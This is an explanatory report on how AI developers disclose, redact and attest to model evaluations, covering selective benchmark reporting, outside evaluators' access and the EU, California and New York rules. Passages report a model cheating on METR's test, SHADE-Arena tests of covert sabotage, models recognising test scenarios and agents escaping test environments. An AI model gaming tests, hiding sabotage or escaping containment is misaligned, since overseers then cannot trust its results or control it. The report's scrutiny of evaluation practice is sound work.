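A confidence interval would not reveal the problem, because it would look the same if the developer had tested only one variant. For 89 correct answers out of 100, Wilson's formula gives about 81% to 94%, which contains the true 83% but is centred too high.

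Assuming independence probably overstates the effect. The same questions tend to be difficult for all variants of a model, so their scores rise and fall together. If every variant has the same chance of success on any given question, their scores differ only by run-to-run variation. With the variance of 0.041 per question used earlier for the repeated runs, the best of ten would then be about 3 points above the average instead of 6. But real variants differ in ability, so a developer that picks the highest scorer may also be choosing a better model. This is legitimate if the developer releases the variant it scored, although luck will still have raised the score somewhat.

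*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) documents this kind of selection on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. The leaderboard's operators let some companies test several variants privately and publish the score of only one. Between January and March 2025, the researchers tracked 27 private variants from Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, ten from Google, and one from the startup Reka. Meta's total rises to 43 when Arena's separate image leaderboard is included.

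To measure how much chance affects scores, the researchers submitted two copies of a small model, Aya-Vision-8B, without telling Arena they were identical. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of roughly 20 points, so two identical models should differ by about 12 points on average, and a gap of 17 is unremarkable. If Meta's 27 variants had been equally good, with margins of the same size, the highest score would have been about 22 points above their average.

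The team also submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1097 and 1059, and nine other models ranked between them. Some of that gap may reflect a real difference in quality. The researchers had a stake in the subject, because Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, supplied some of their data and submitted the test models. But a reader can check the result for the identical copies with simple arithmetic.

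According to The Decoder, Yann LeCun, then leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, later told the *Financial Times* that the Llama 4 results were "fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. If so, this was another form of selection, and readers could not conclude that any single model could achieve all the published scores. LeCun was on bad terms with the company by then. Particle.news' *Yann LeCun Says Meta "Fudged" Llama 4 Benchmarks* reports that Meta's Ahmad Al-Dahle had earlier blamed differences between cloud services for outsiders' failure to replicate the results.

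A developer that wants its model to look harmless in a safety test would publish the lowest score. Under the same assumptions, the worst of ten variants would score about 77%, making the model seem 6 points less capable than it is. On the second virology task, Anthropic said that it reported the highest scores across several snapshots of its models, which was cautious for a test of dangerous ability. Developers should state how many variants they tested and how they chose which result to publish, because the direction of the bias depends on that choice.

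### What outside evaluators say they lacked

Some organisations test models before release with a developer's cooperation. They know more than an ordinary reader, but their reports still describe important gaps.

One gap is limited testing time. METR wrote that it tested OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini in 2025 "in a relatively short time" and with only simple scaffolds, in a passage quoted in TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*. METR expected that more elicitation could produce higher scores, so its result was closer to a lower bound on the models' capabilities.

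Evaluators may also have a narrow assignment. METR (2025) reviewed how OpenAI had tested whether someone could fine-tune its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b to reach dangerous levels of ability. METR made 17 recommendations, but the review was intentionally narrow, and OpenAI's guidelines defined which recommendations were in scope. Such a review can find faults in the experiments it covers, but it does not establish whether the release was safe.

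Evaluators are also limited in what they may publish. METR did the gpt-oss review under a nondisclosure agreement and had to send the post to OpenAI for approval. It worked under similar terms when it evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025 and GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 (METR, 2026). When a report discloses such terms, readers still can't tell what, if anything, the developer asked the evaluator to remove.

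METR has given some of that information for GPT-5. Lucas Sato, a METR staff member, listed the redactions in an online discussion: details of METR's questions to OpenAI, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report. He added that none of the redactions affected METR's conclusions or tone. This is reassuring, but readers have to take his word for it. A list like his would be useful in the report itself.

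Evaluators other than METR also face these gaps. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and O'Brien, 2026) finds that outside evaluators often get limited access to the model, limited information and little time, all of which can make their evaluations less rigorous. Most have also had no access to developers' live internal systems, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026). They may find that a model can evade a monitor but be unable to tell whether the company's own monitors cover every place the company uses the model.

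Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) adds that, until recently, outsiders often tested only the final checkpoint, shortly before public release. By then a company may have been using the model internally for months. Apollo Research argues that such tests could not have caught recent incidents that began much earlier in development. It wants evaluators to have the same access as employees. That could bring Apollo Research paid work, but this interest doesn't undermine its point about timing.

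These accounts come from a few organisations, and METR's mostly concern one developer. OpenAI's disclosures to METR seem to have become more complete. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR the final checkpoint, a "railfree" version, the model's raw reasoning, a setup guide for outside assessors, and updated answers to a questionnaire about risks.

### Access and evidence

In September 2026, the heads of leading AI companies promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Brookings responded on 24 September with *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026). As its title indicates, it warns against treating access as proof of anything, and asks how to ensure the results are useful.

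An evaluator with access still needs a definite question, a test that the developer could fail, enough time to run it, and permission to publish the answer. An evaluator who spends a month on site without a definite question learns little that could change a reader's mind.

The GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation shows that good access may not produce a clear measurement. METR tried to estimate how long a software task the model could complete, but the model sometimes cheated. According to eWeek's July 2026 article on the evaluation, the estimate was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. The higher figure was outside the range in which METR considers its test reliable. More documents from OpenAI would not have settled which figure to use, because the problem lay in the test. METR published how the estimate depended on the rule for counting cheating,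 which was more informative than either figure alone.

The reply to Brookings is that private access can make up for a thin public report. METR's work on GPT-5 supports this. OpenAI answered an "assurance checklist", a set of questions about factors that could have made the results misleading, and METR reports that the answers increased its confidence in the measured capabilities and the monitoring results. The evaluation improved without the public needing to see every answer.

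How far this helps a reader depends on how likely the evaluator was to find a fault. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that a developer's test has a serious flaw, and an evaluator with private access reports finding none. If the evaluator would have caught such a flaw 80% of the time, and never raises a false alarm, the reader's estimate should fall to about 5%:

(0.2 × 0.2) / (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8) ≈ 0.05

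Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that a model has a serious problem, and an evaluator then reports finding none. If the evaluator had only a 20% chance of catching the problem, the reader's estimate should fall only to about 17%. An evaluator could write "we had access and found no problem" whether its chance of catching the problem was high or low, so the reader needs to know what the evaluator examined, for how long, and what it could not see.

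Brookings and its critics can therefore both be right, because private access can replace public detail, but only if the evaluator publishes enough about its own work. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter signed by more than 100 people, calls on evaluators to be open about their methods and findings, the nature of their access, and the terms of the evaluation. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify specific safety claims by the developer and report the results publicly.

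OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors on 16 November, and it is too early to judge how well these arrangements will work. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September.

### What a missing detail does not show

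A missing detail is not evidence that a test was bad. Developers leave details out because they are short of time, the details are sensitive, or nobody thought to include them. None of the three 2025 reports the analysts compared contained a sample question, so its absence can't help a reader tell the better tests from the worse. Anthropic's 33-question test was well designed in some respects. People with relevant experience wrote the questions, outside experts graded the answers, and Anthropic compared the model with novices, people with some training, and specialists with doctorates.

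An omission is a little more suspicious if competitors report the detail and leaving it out makes the model look safer. The missing human scores for Gemini 2.5 Pro partly fit that description, since the other two companies reported the human baseline for the VCT. But the analysts found the expert scores in other publications, so concealment is a fairly weak explanation.

A serious omission can also accompany an accurate score. OpenAI published results for its small open-weight model gpt-oss-20b using tools, but disclosed neither the tools nor the software that ran them. *In harmony with gpt-oss* describes how Borislav Mavrin worked out the tools from the model's behaviour. Even without a list of tools, the model kept generating calls to the ones it had learned in training. Mavrin then built software that sent messages in the model's own format, and the model scored 60.4% on SWE-bench Verified,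 close to the 60.7% that Nexairi Mentis, a news site, gives as OpenAI's published figure.

That difference is one or two tasks out of 500. Such a close match is good evidence that OpenAI reported the score accurately, though it doesn't show that the benchmark measures programming ability well. If Mavrin had scored 50%, nobody outside OpenAI could have told whether the published score was too high or he had guessed the tools wrongly.

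## What may be withheld, and who should see it instead

Developers sometimes have good reasons for leaving details out of a public report. Test questions about making a biological weapon could help someone make one, and a test is less useful once models have trained on its answers. But each reason justifies withholding only certain details, and the developer can usually publish something informative in their place.

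| Reason | What may stay private | What to publish anyway | Who should see the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous content | Questions and answers with usable steps | Number and format of items, how experts checked the key, scores and margins of error | Vetted government institutes and assessors |
| Help for attackers | Working methods of getting round safeguards | Which safeguards were on, how many attacks testers tried, hours spent | The model's developer and government institutes |
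| Contamination | Most items and their answers | A sample item, topics, sizes of the public and private parts | An independent holder, but not the developer |
| Recognition of the test | Exact scenarios, wording and file names | Type and number of scenarios, how often the model showed signs of recognising them | An outside assessor |
| Commercial secrecy | Training methods and data filtering | Model version, number of runs, scoring rules | An assessor bound by confidentiality |

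### How far each reason goes

McCaslin and colleagues list some details that could be dangerous to publish: how to acquire a chemical or biological weapon, how to carry out a critical part of an attack, and little-known facts about particular pathogens. The number of questions and the margin of error are not details of this kind. While writing STREAM, the team changed or dropped the criteria that its expert advisers flagged as sensitive. It kept those on item counts, formats and uncertainty, which is fairly good evidence that this information is safe to publish, at least for chemical and biological tests.

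A detailed breakdown of scores is riskier to publish than a total. Separate scores for each stage of an attack, for example, could show an attacker where the model would help most. ISED advises evaluators to analyse what people could infer from adversarial test results before sharing them.

Publishing a working jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safeguards, lets anyone use it. A developer can still report how hard its testers tried. In McCaslin and colleagues' sample text, an invented company reports 47 jailbreaking techniques and a total of 240 person-hours spent on these and other attacks, without describing any of the prompts. There is also less reason to withhold a jailbreak once the developer has fixed the flaw it exploits, unless other companies' models still have that flaw.

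Contamination justifies withholding most of a test's questions and answers, but almost nothing else. If one published question from a 200-question test gets into the training data, the score can rise by at most half a percentage point.

A model might also recognise a test environment because it has read a description of it. Keeping the description secret only partly solves this problem, since models can recognise an artificial scenario they have never seen. Anthropic argued that it had largely dealt with such risks by generating many of its test scenarios anew in each run, but METR expected in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) that models could still tell these scenarios were artificial. A developer may therefore keep the exact scenarios private, but not its findings on whether the model recognised them as artificial.

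Commercial secrecy is the least persuasive reason for withholding information, because it protects the company and not the public. It can justify withholding the details of a training method, but it hardly justifies withholding the number of attempts per question. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* suggests giving a full account of elicitation methods, which may be commercially valuable, to an independent party who can check that the testers followed best practice and confirm this publicly.

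### Building the public version

A developer with a private test of, say, 200 questions on hazardous laboratory work can start by publishing one question and answer with the dangerous parts removed. McCaslin and colleagues provide a sample that removes the pathogen and the genetic change from the question but keeps the instruction to give targets, procedures, safety measures and a way of checking the result. It replaces the protocol in the answer with a note that four steps of about 600 words are missing. It also gives the question's difficulty, which is in the 54th percentile. Readers can see that the test requires detailed planning and not just recall, which they couldn't tell about Anthropic's 33 bioweapons questions.

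If redaction would leave too little of a real question, the developer can write a synthetic one of the same kind. Readers can't check whether it resembles the real ones, so someone who has seen both should confirm that it does. If a real question is published instead, the same person could pick it at random so that the developer can't choose an unusually impressive one.

The next item is a description of how the developer made and checked the data. ISED recommends providing this in place of the dataset itself, with enough metadata to help others assess the results. For the 200 questions, the developer might state that two virologists wrote them, a third answered them without seeing the answer key, and the team dropped the nine on which they disagreed.

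The developer then gives the full test to a trusted body and writes separate versions of the findings for different readers. ISED distinguishes the public from trusted bodies, such as government institutes, and from the developers or owners of the tested system, who may need details of its vulnerabilities to fix them. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026) describes agreements that already do some of this. They give NIST's AI centre, CAISI, privileged access to models before and after release, and provide for confidential sharing of results to improve safeguards.

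Who should see withheld material depends on why it is withheld. The model's developer should see a jailbreak that an outsider has found, but not the test questions an outsider is withholding to prevent contamination. Running a private test through the developer's own servers can undo that protection, because the developer then receives every question.

### Held-out items and marker strings

Comparing a model's scores on the public and held-out items, as ISED recommends, can reveal contamination only if the two parts are equally difficult and large enough. The 95% margin on the gap between the scores is

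1.96 √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n*₁ + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*₂)

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the scores on the two parts and *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of items. With 400 public items, 100 private ones and scores near 80%, the margin is about 9 points, so a real gap of 5 points could easily go unnoticed. With 250 items in each part it is 7 points.

The gap can also understate the problem, because a developer can train on items generated from the public ones, which may raise the score on both the public and the withheld items. In ISED's view, creators can therefore substantially reduce the risk only by withholding a large proportion of the items, though evaluators still disagree about how large.

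The unique identifier that Reuel and colleagues recommend adding to test files is usually a long random code, called a marker string or canary string. Outsiders can also use it to check for copying by giving a model the beginning of the code and seeing whether it completes the rest. A model that completes it has almost certainly trained on text containing the code, since the rest is practically impossible to guess. But that text may have been a web page discussing the code rather than the test itself. A model may also have seen the questions and still fail to complete the code, either because it didn't memorise the code or because someone had copied the questions without it.

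### How much public release raises scores

The effect depends on how many answers the model has memorised and how well it would have done anyway. If it has memorised a share *c* of the answers, and its accuracy on the other questions is *a*, then

inflation = *c*(1 − *a*)

assuming that the memorised questions are no easier than the rest. With a fifth of the answers memorised, a model that would have scored 50% gains 10 points, and one that would have scored 95% gains only 1.

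In 2024, researchers at Scale AI wrote roughly 1,200 new arithmetic problems to match GSM8K, a public set of school mathematics problems, and tested models on both. Accuracy was up to 8% lower on the new problems, and several families of models did consistently worse on them. Leading models showed little difference. That may mean they had not memorised the public problems, but memorising the answers would also add little to the score of a model that can already solve nearly all of them.

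The study is more than two years old and covers one easy kind of question, so it is a poor guide to how much current models gain on current tests. Developers could provide better evidence by publishing their models' scores on the public and held-out parts of each benchmark side by side.

### What an attestation has to state

STREAM excuses a sensitive omission only if the model report confirms that the developer shared that specific information with an independent party, which then provides an attestation, a statement that it has seen the details. For the 200-question test, a useful attestation might read:

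> We read all 200 questions and answers in version 3, and the full report of 4 May. The marked gaps are the only text the developer removed. We agree that this text could help an attacker. Nothing in it would change the report's conclusion. We checked the answers to 50 randomly chosen questions and found no errors. We did not rerun the test. The developer paid our costs. It could ask us to remove confidential details but not to change our findings.

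The number of questions checked matters. If ten of the 200 answers were wrong, a random check of 50 would miss all ten about 5% of the time. Finding no errors therefore makes a badly flawed answer key unlikely, but a few errors could easily remain.

The closest real examples are METR's reviews of two Anthropic reports on sabotage risk, the risk that a model's own actions contribute to a later catastrophe. METR had the unredacted text of both reports. It assessed the redactions' general scope, whether it agreed with the stated reasons for them, whether they struck a reasonable balance with the public's interest, and whether they affected any of its disagreements with Anthropic.

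METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) found that the redactions were fairly small, mostly concerned how Anthropic trains its models, and were all marked in place, so readers know the rest of the text is intact. METR also asked Anthropic to summarise the withheld evidence that Claude Opus 4 was not dramatically more capable than Claude Sonnet 3.7. The final report disclosed that METR had seen an estimate of the increase in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) used to train Opus 4. The only redacted material that METR thought mattered to its assessment was this estimate and some details on how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4.

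METR's March 2026 review of Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6 covers five redactions. Anthropic had labelled four of them as intellectual property and one as public safety. METR found that one of the four contained no intellectual property but was commercially sensitive, and that the public safety label should also have mentioned operational security. It accepted all five redactions but noted that Anthropic could have published part of one passage with little downside. METR also agreed with the report that the overall risk was very low, but was uncertain about the claim that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's assessment.

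Some of the most important private information in that review came from correspondence, not from a redacted passage. Anthropic told METR that its experiments in SHADE-Arena, which tests whether a model can carry out suspicious side tasks unnoticed, had methodological problems. Opus 4.6 had probably done worse than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about the model's performance on the test, but slightly more inclined to expect undetected problems in Anthropic's other experiments. The sabotage report omitted this information, and readers know about it only because METR published it. METR did not judge whether each privately shared detail belonged in the report. An attestation that covers only the marked gaps can miss problems like this.

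METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, has a shorter statement on redactions. According to this single sentence in the summary, the companies redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions beyond what the report explicitly notes. Readers can tell from it whether the omissions mattered to METR, but not what they concerned or why the companies wanted them.

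All of these examples concern risk assessments, not withheld test questions. The three model reports from spring 2025 apparently had no adequate attestation for their withheld questions, since an adequate one would have earned them credit for the missing samples.

Sato thought it reasonable for OpenAI to review METR's GPT-5 report before publication, partly because METR did not intend the report as "a robust formal oversight artifact". By that reasoning, an attestation that regulators or the public will rely on needs stricter review terms, and should at least state what the developer was allowed to change.

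### NIST's tests on blind data

NIST (2026) has started a programme, AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), that tests models on data their developers have not seen. An organisation submits a dataset that others can't access and a task to perform on it. Developers volunteer their models, and NIST runs the tests in a closed environment. According to its *FAQs*, NIST protects both the data and the models as controlled unclassified information, a US government category for material that is sensitive but not classified.

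NIST's *AITE Overview* lists the three tests available at the launch in July 2026.

| Test | What the model has to do | Trials | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum dots (tiny structures that trap electrons) | Estimate the probability that an image shows one dot, two dots or none | 641 | Mean squared error against experts' labels |
| Human genome | Judge from an image and text whether all the listed genetic variants are correct | 10,000 | Average of two error rates |
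| Public safety | Decide whether three video frames show an emergency | 3,000 | Weighted combination of two error rates |

NIST plans to publish the name of each model, the dataset, the task, the metric and the score with its uncertainty. Its *AITE Test Results* has columns for the submission date and a 95% confidence interval. A reader can interpret much of this information without seeing the data. On the genome test, for example, a model that always answers "correct" makes no errors of one kind and every possible error of the other, so it scores 50%.

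NIST also promises to post results for all submitted systems and to identify the organisations that submitted them. If it does, a company won't be able to submit ten variants and reveal only the best, as Chatbot Arena allowed. The planned results do not name the data's owner. Naming the owner would be useful because an owner that also builds models has already seen the test.

The programme is too new to judge. It began with results from one open-source example model from autumn 2025, and NIST warns against expecting similar performance on new data and tasks. None of the first three tests measures a dangerous capability, though NIST hopes eventually to have hundreds, including some on sensitive government data.

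### Private benchmarks and the people who hold them

Some benchmarks are kept private because developers can't train on questions they have never received, or because the questions are too dangerous to publish. But outsiders can't find the mistakes in a private benchmark. FutureHouse had to read the questions in Humanity's Last Exam to report that some of the answers were wrong, and Zhu and colleagues had to run τ-bench's tasks to show that an agent that did nothing passed some of them. A private test could have the same faults for years. It could also favour one company's models, for instance if its creators removed the questions that one model got right.

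There can be good reasons to keep a test private, but doing so makes it harder for outsiders to check. The holder can address much of this problem. It can have independent experts check a random sample of the questions and publish the error rate. Before testing starts, it can also publish a cryptographic hash of the test files, which is a short code calculated from them. Changing even one question would almost certainly change the code, so an auditor who sees the files later can confirm that they are the originals. If contamination is the only concern, the holder can release old questions after replacing them, so that outsiders can check all the answers. This doesn't work for questions that will still be dangerous in ten years.

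Someone also has to check whoever keeps the held-out data. ISED considers impartial third parties well suited to keeping it, including the members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. ISED wrote its guidance for a series by that network's members, so it is partly recommending its own group. ISED itself wants evaluators to disclose this sort of interest, though the interest doesn't make its advice wrong.

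The US government has gone further towards secrecy. An executive order from June 2026 sets up classified tests of models' cyber capabilities. In *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), published by the Federation of American Scientists, Mingyan Liu objects that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside body to catch errors. Liu proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the standards, while government agencies keep the final decision. These centres don't depend on money from AI developers, but they have contracts with the Department of Defense and work with the agencies they would be checking, so they would be more independent of the companies than of the government.

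Outsiders have had trouble learning even how the government's voluntary testing framework works. The AI critic Gary Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, reports that the government released 132 pages of records in September after the non-profit Protect Democracy sued, but that these revealed the framework only "very partly". According to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, the administration then declined to produce key documents, despite an agreement it had made with the group that month. Cyberattack tasks can justifiably stay secret, but knowing who checks the answer key seems much less likely to help an attacker.

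Private holders also need to keep the material safe. For METR's *2025 SOC 2 Type 1 Report* (2025), an outside auditor examined whether METR had designed suitable controls, but this type of audit doesn't test whether the controls work over a period of time. METR's *Updates* reports that in 2026 attackers stole a key for accessing public models and later probed METR's public-facing systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information in either case. A developer that hands its unredacted tests to an outside body relies on that body's security as well as its judgement, so an attestation should also state where the material is stored and when the holder will delete it.

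## What laws and official guidance require

None of the laws covered here requires developers to publish a full account of a test setup. The European Union requires the most detail, but developers report it to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, and the public gets at most a summary. California requires large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments. The specific advice on datasets, settings and margins of error is in voluntary guidance.

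### The AI Act's documentation duties

Article 53 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, to document how they trained and tested each model and what the evaluations found. They must give this documentation to the AI Office or national authorities on request. Free and open-source models are exempt unless they carry "systemic risk", a category for the most advanced models. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations belongs in this category. Article 55 also requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them with state-of-the-art protocols and tools, and to conduct and document adversarial testing.

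Annex XI, which lists what the documentation must contain, explicitly covers data used for testing as well as training. Where applicable, the provider has to give the data's type and origin, the number of data points, their main characteristics, and how it obtained, selected and cleaned them. These items overlap with about half of a datasheet. On a natural reading, a provider that built a test by discarding every question current models could answer would have to disclose that filter.

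The Act's definition of testing data leaves some room for argument, however. It covers data used in an independent evaluation to confirm an AI system's expected performance before release. A company could claim that a test its own staff run for dangerous abilities does not confirm expected performance and so falls outside the definition.

For models with systemic risk, Annex XI also requires a detailed description of the evaluation strategies and results, including the criteria, the metrics and the method for identifying limitations. It does not mention simulators, tools, token budgets or human baselines. Annex XII entitles companies that build products on a model to less information, which includes the type, origin and curation of the test data but not the evaluation results. Authorities must keep trade secrets in the documentation confidential.

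### The model report under the Code of Practice

The Code of Practice adds detail to much of what the Act states only in general terms. Providers may follow it or demonstrate compliance by other appropriate methods, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Meta declined to sign the code in 2025. The European Commission says the safety and security chapter is relevant only to the small number of providers whose models carry systemic risk. The *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* covers the documentation that all providers must provide.

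Under the safety and security chapter, reproduced in *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), a signatory sends the AI Office a model report before placing a model on the market. The report must include all evaluation results relevant to understanding the systemic risks. For these evaluations, the signatory describes the tests and tasks, how it ran and scored them, and how it elicited the model's abilities. It also compares the scores with human baselines where applicable, and across model versions and evaluation settings.

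This would have filled several gaps that the STREAM comparison found in the spring 2025 reports, including missing sample questions and elicitation details. Signatories must also state the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which their justification for accepting the risks would no longer hold.

Signatories must provide at least five randomly chosen inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Five samples are enough to show what kind of task the model faced, but too few to check the quality of a test. If 10% of the questions are faulty, a random sample of five will include no faulty questions 59% of the time (0.9⁵). The AI Office would need 29 samples to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one faulty question. The AI Office can request more than five, and signatories must then supply "a sufficiently large number".

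The duty to report all relevant results makes selective publication harder, but it is weaker than preregistration because the company still decides which results are relevant and the AI Office has no earlier list to compare with the report.

Another provision would help the AI Office distinguish a safe model from a dangerous one with effective safeguards. Signatories compare the model's risks when safeguards are in place with its risks when it is fully elicited. They also describe how the versions they sell or use differ, and provide the system prompt.

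The reporting measure does not mention margins of error, answer-key checks or the ranges of a simulator's parameters. Elsewhere, the Code of Practice lists simulations as a possible evaluation method, so a developer may rely on one without any explicit duty to report the parameter values it used. Small and medium-sized companies may also report in less detail to suit their capacity.

#### Appendix 3

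Appendix 3 requires evaluations to show internal validity, external validity and reproducibility, according to the international evaluation network's summary. Internal validity means that the result reflects what the model did rather than a flaw in the method. τ-bench's airline tasks fell short of this because an agent could pass some of them by doing nothing. External validity means that the result carries over to real conditions, which SimVerity's lamp experiments tested directly. A result is reproducible if repeating the evaluation with the same data, code and conditions gives a consistent answer.

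Appendix 3 probably requires some details that the reporting measure leaves out, because a developer can hardly demonstrate reproducibility without recording the simulator's parameters and random seeds. But Appendix 3 doesn't list these details, so a developer and the AI Office could disagree about how much detail is enough.

The appendix sets more specific requirements for elicitation, which the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarises. Signatories must use at least state-of-the-art methods that minimise both under-elicitation and deception by the model. The methods must also match the abilities of likely misusers and the model's expected use. Examples include adjusting the computing budget, scaffold, tools and prompts, and fine-tuning the model. A developer that gave its model a small token budget would therefore have to explain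 why a determined attacker would not use a larger one.

#### What the public gets

The AI Office receives the model report unredacted, except where national security law requires redactions. It may allow a company acting in good faith to deliver the full report up to 15 business days late, if the company provides an interim version immediately. Signatories keep detailed descriptions of their evaluations for at least ten years after release.

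The public is entitled to much less, and the five samples can stay entirely private. Signatories have to publish a summary only if and to the extent that it is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risks. They may remove anything that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information.

The Code of Practice partly makes up for this by helping outside evaluators after release. Signatories must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable version, its reasoning where available, and the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model qualifies as similarly safe to an earlier one. Signatories may not train on the evaluators' questions without express permission, which lowers the risk of contamination.

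Signatories may not retaliate against evaluators who follow certain conditions. They also may not delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days, unless a longer delay is exceptionally necessary. These terms are much better for readers than an open-ended right of approval, but they apply to monitoring after release, when the company has already made its decision. For evaluators who work on a model before release, the developer describes their access and resources in the model report and attaches any available reports, subject to existing confidentiality agreements. A nondisclosure agreement such as METR's could therefore limit what the AI Office sees.

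### Enforcement and the European inquiries

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission has been able to enforce them only since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate models itself, and require providers to restrict, withdraw or recall them. Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaking the Act's rules, refusing access to a model, or giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in response to a formal request for documents. Leaving information out of a reply to the Commission can therefore lead to a fine, even if the same omission would only be unhelpful in a public system card. Breaking the Code of Practice is not an offence in itself, but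 a signatory that does so loses its simplest way of showing that it complies with the Act.

The first serious use of these powers may concern test environments. In July 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both disclosed that their agents had escaped from test environments. By mid-October, the Commission had reportedly asked both companies how they contain and test their models (*EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports*, The Next Web, 2026). According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as soon as that month.

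Some lawyers argue that the Act doesn't reach such testing because Article 2 exempts research, testing and development before a model is on the market. The exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, but the Act defines this as a deliberate trial of a system for its intended purpose, which hardly describes an accidental escape. The best counterargument is that Article 55 requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks that may stem from a model's development as well as its release and use. That duty would mean little if everything before release were exempt.

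The scope of the exemption will probably also determine how much the Commission can learn about test environments for unreleased models. If the exemption is broad, a developer might have to describe its isolation and monitoring only for models it goes on to sell.

### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since 1 January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its main duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million.

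A large developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new model or a substantially modified version. The report must give basic facts, such as the release date and intended uses, and summarise the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and how far outside evaluators took part. A system card can serve as the report.

The law does not specify what a summary of an assessment must contain, and it does not mention datasets, environments, elicitation or uncertainty. A developer could plausibly satisfy the clause by writing that it had tested whether a model could help with biological weapons, that the model stayed below its threshold, and that one outside group took part, even though a reader couldn't tell what the test was. The law encourages developers to match or exceed industry best practice in these disclosures, but does not require it.

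SB 53 can still make details compulsory indirectly. Large developers must publish and follow a safety framework that describes, among other things, how they assess dangerous capabilities. If a company promises in its framework to publish the number of runs and the elicitation methods for each test, the state can enforce that promise. But this also gives cautious companies a reason to promise as little as possible.

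The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. A developer that described a weak test as a strong one could be liable. An omission would be harder to prosecute, because the attorney general would have to show that the omission made the published statement misleading.

SB 53 lets developers redact their published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. Developers must describe and justify each redaction as far as the reason for it allows, and keep the unredacted information for five years. These descriptions resemble the labels that METR checked in Anthropic's sabotage reports, but SB 53 doesn't require an independent party to read the redacted text.

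Large developers separately send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of risk assessments for models they use internally, normally every three months. Developers also report critical safety incidents to the office, generally within 15 days. These include a model deceiving its developer to evade controls or monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, unless the deception occurs in an evaluation designed to elicit it. To decide whether such an incident is reportable, a developer therefore needs an accurate record of what the test environment was designed to elicit.

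The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. A company with annual revenue of $20 billion takes in that much in about 26 minutes. The damage to its reputation from a lawsuit would probably worry such a company more.

### New York's RAISE Act

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, and it is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 required large developers to record their tests and results in enough detail for third parties to replicate the testing procedure, and to keep those records for as long as the model was deployed, plus five years.

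The replication clause was the closest either state came to a reporting standard for test environments. It required developers to keep the information but not to publish it. An investigator could have asked for the simulator settings, prompts and scoring rules, and a developer without them would have been in breach. The amendments Hochul negotiated brought the act close to California's wording and apparently removed the clause.

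The amended act gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident and creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Penalties run up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The act specifies about as little about test setups as SB 53 does, although the new office may ask for more than the statute lists.

### The federal framework

The US government also evaluates frontier models, partly under the June 2026 executive order on classified cyber tests, but it has not published the framework it uses. According to Marcus, the 132 pages of records released after Protect Democracy's lawsuit are almost entirely redacted. They show little except that Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science and technology office, and Ethan Klein, the US chief technology officer, took part in the discussions.

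Outsiders therefore can't tell from the records what a developer has to disclose about its own tests, what result would count against a model, or what happens after a bad result. Even the framework's legal force is unclear. The government presents participation as voluntary, while Marcus describes the framework as a means of evaluating which models can be released. The difference between voluntary and required participation may be small in practice if a company expects trouble for refusing.

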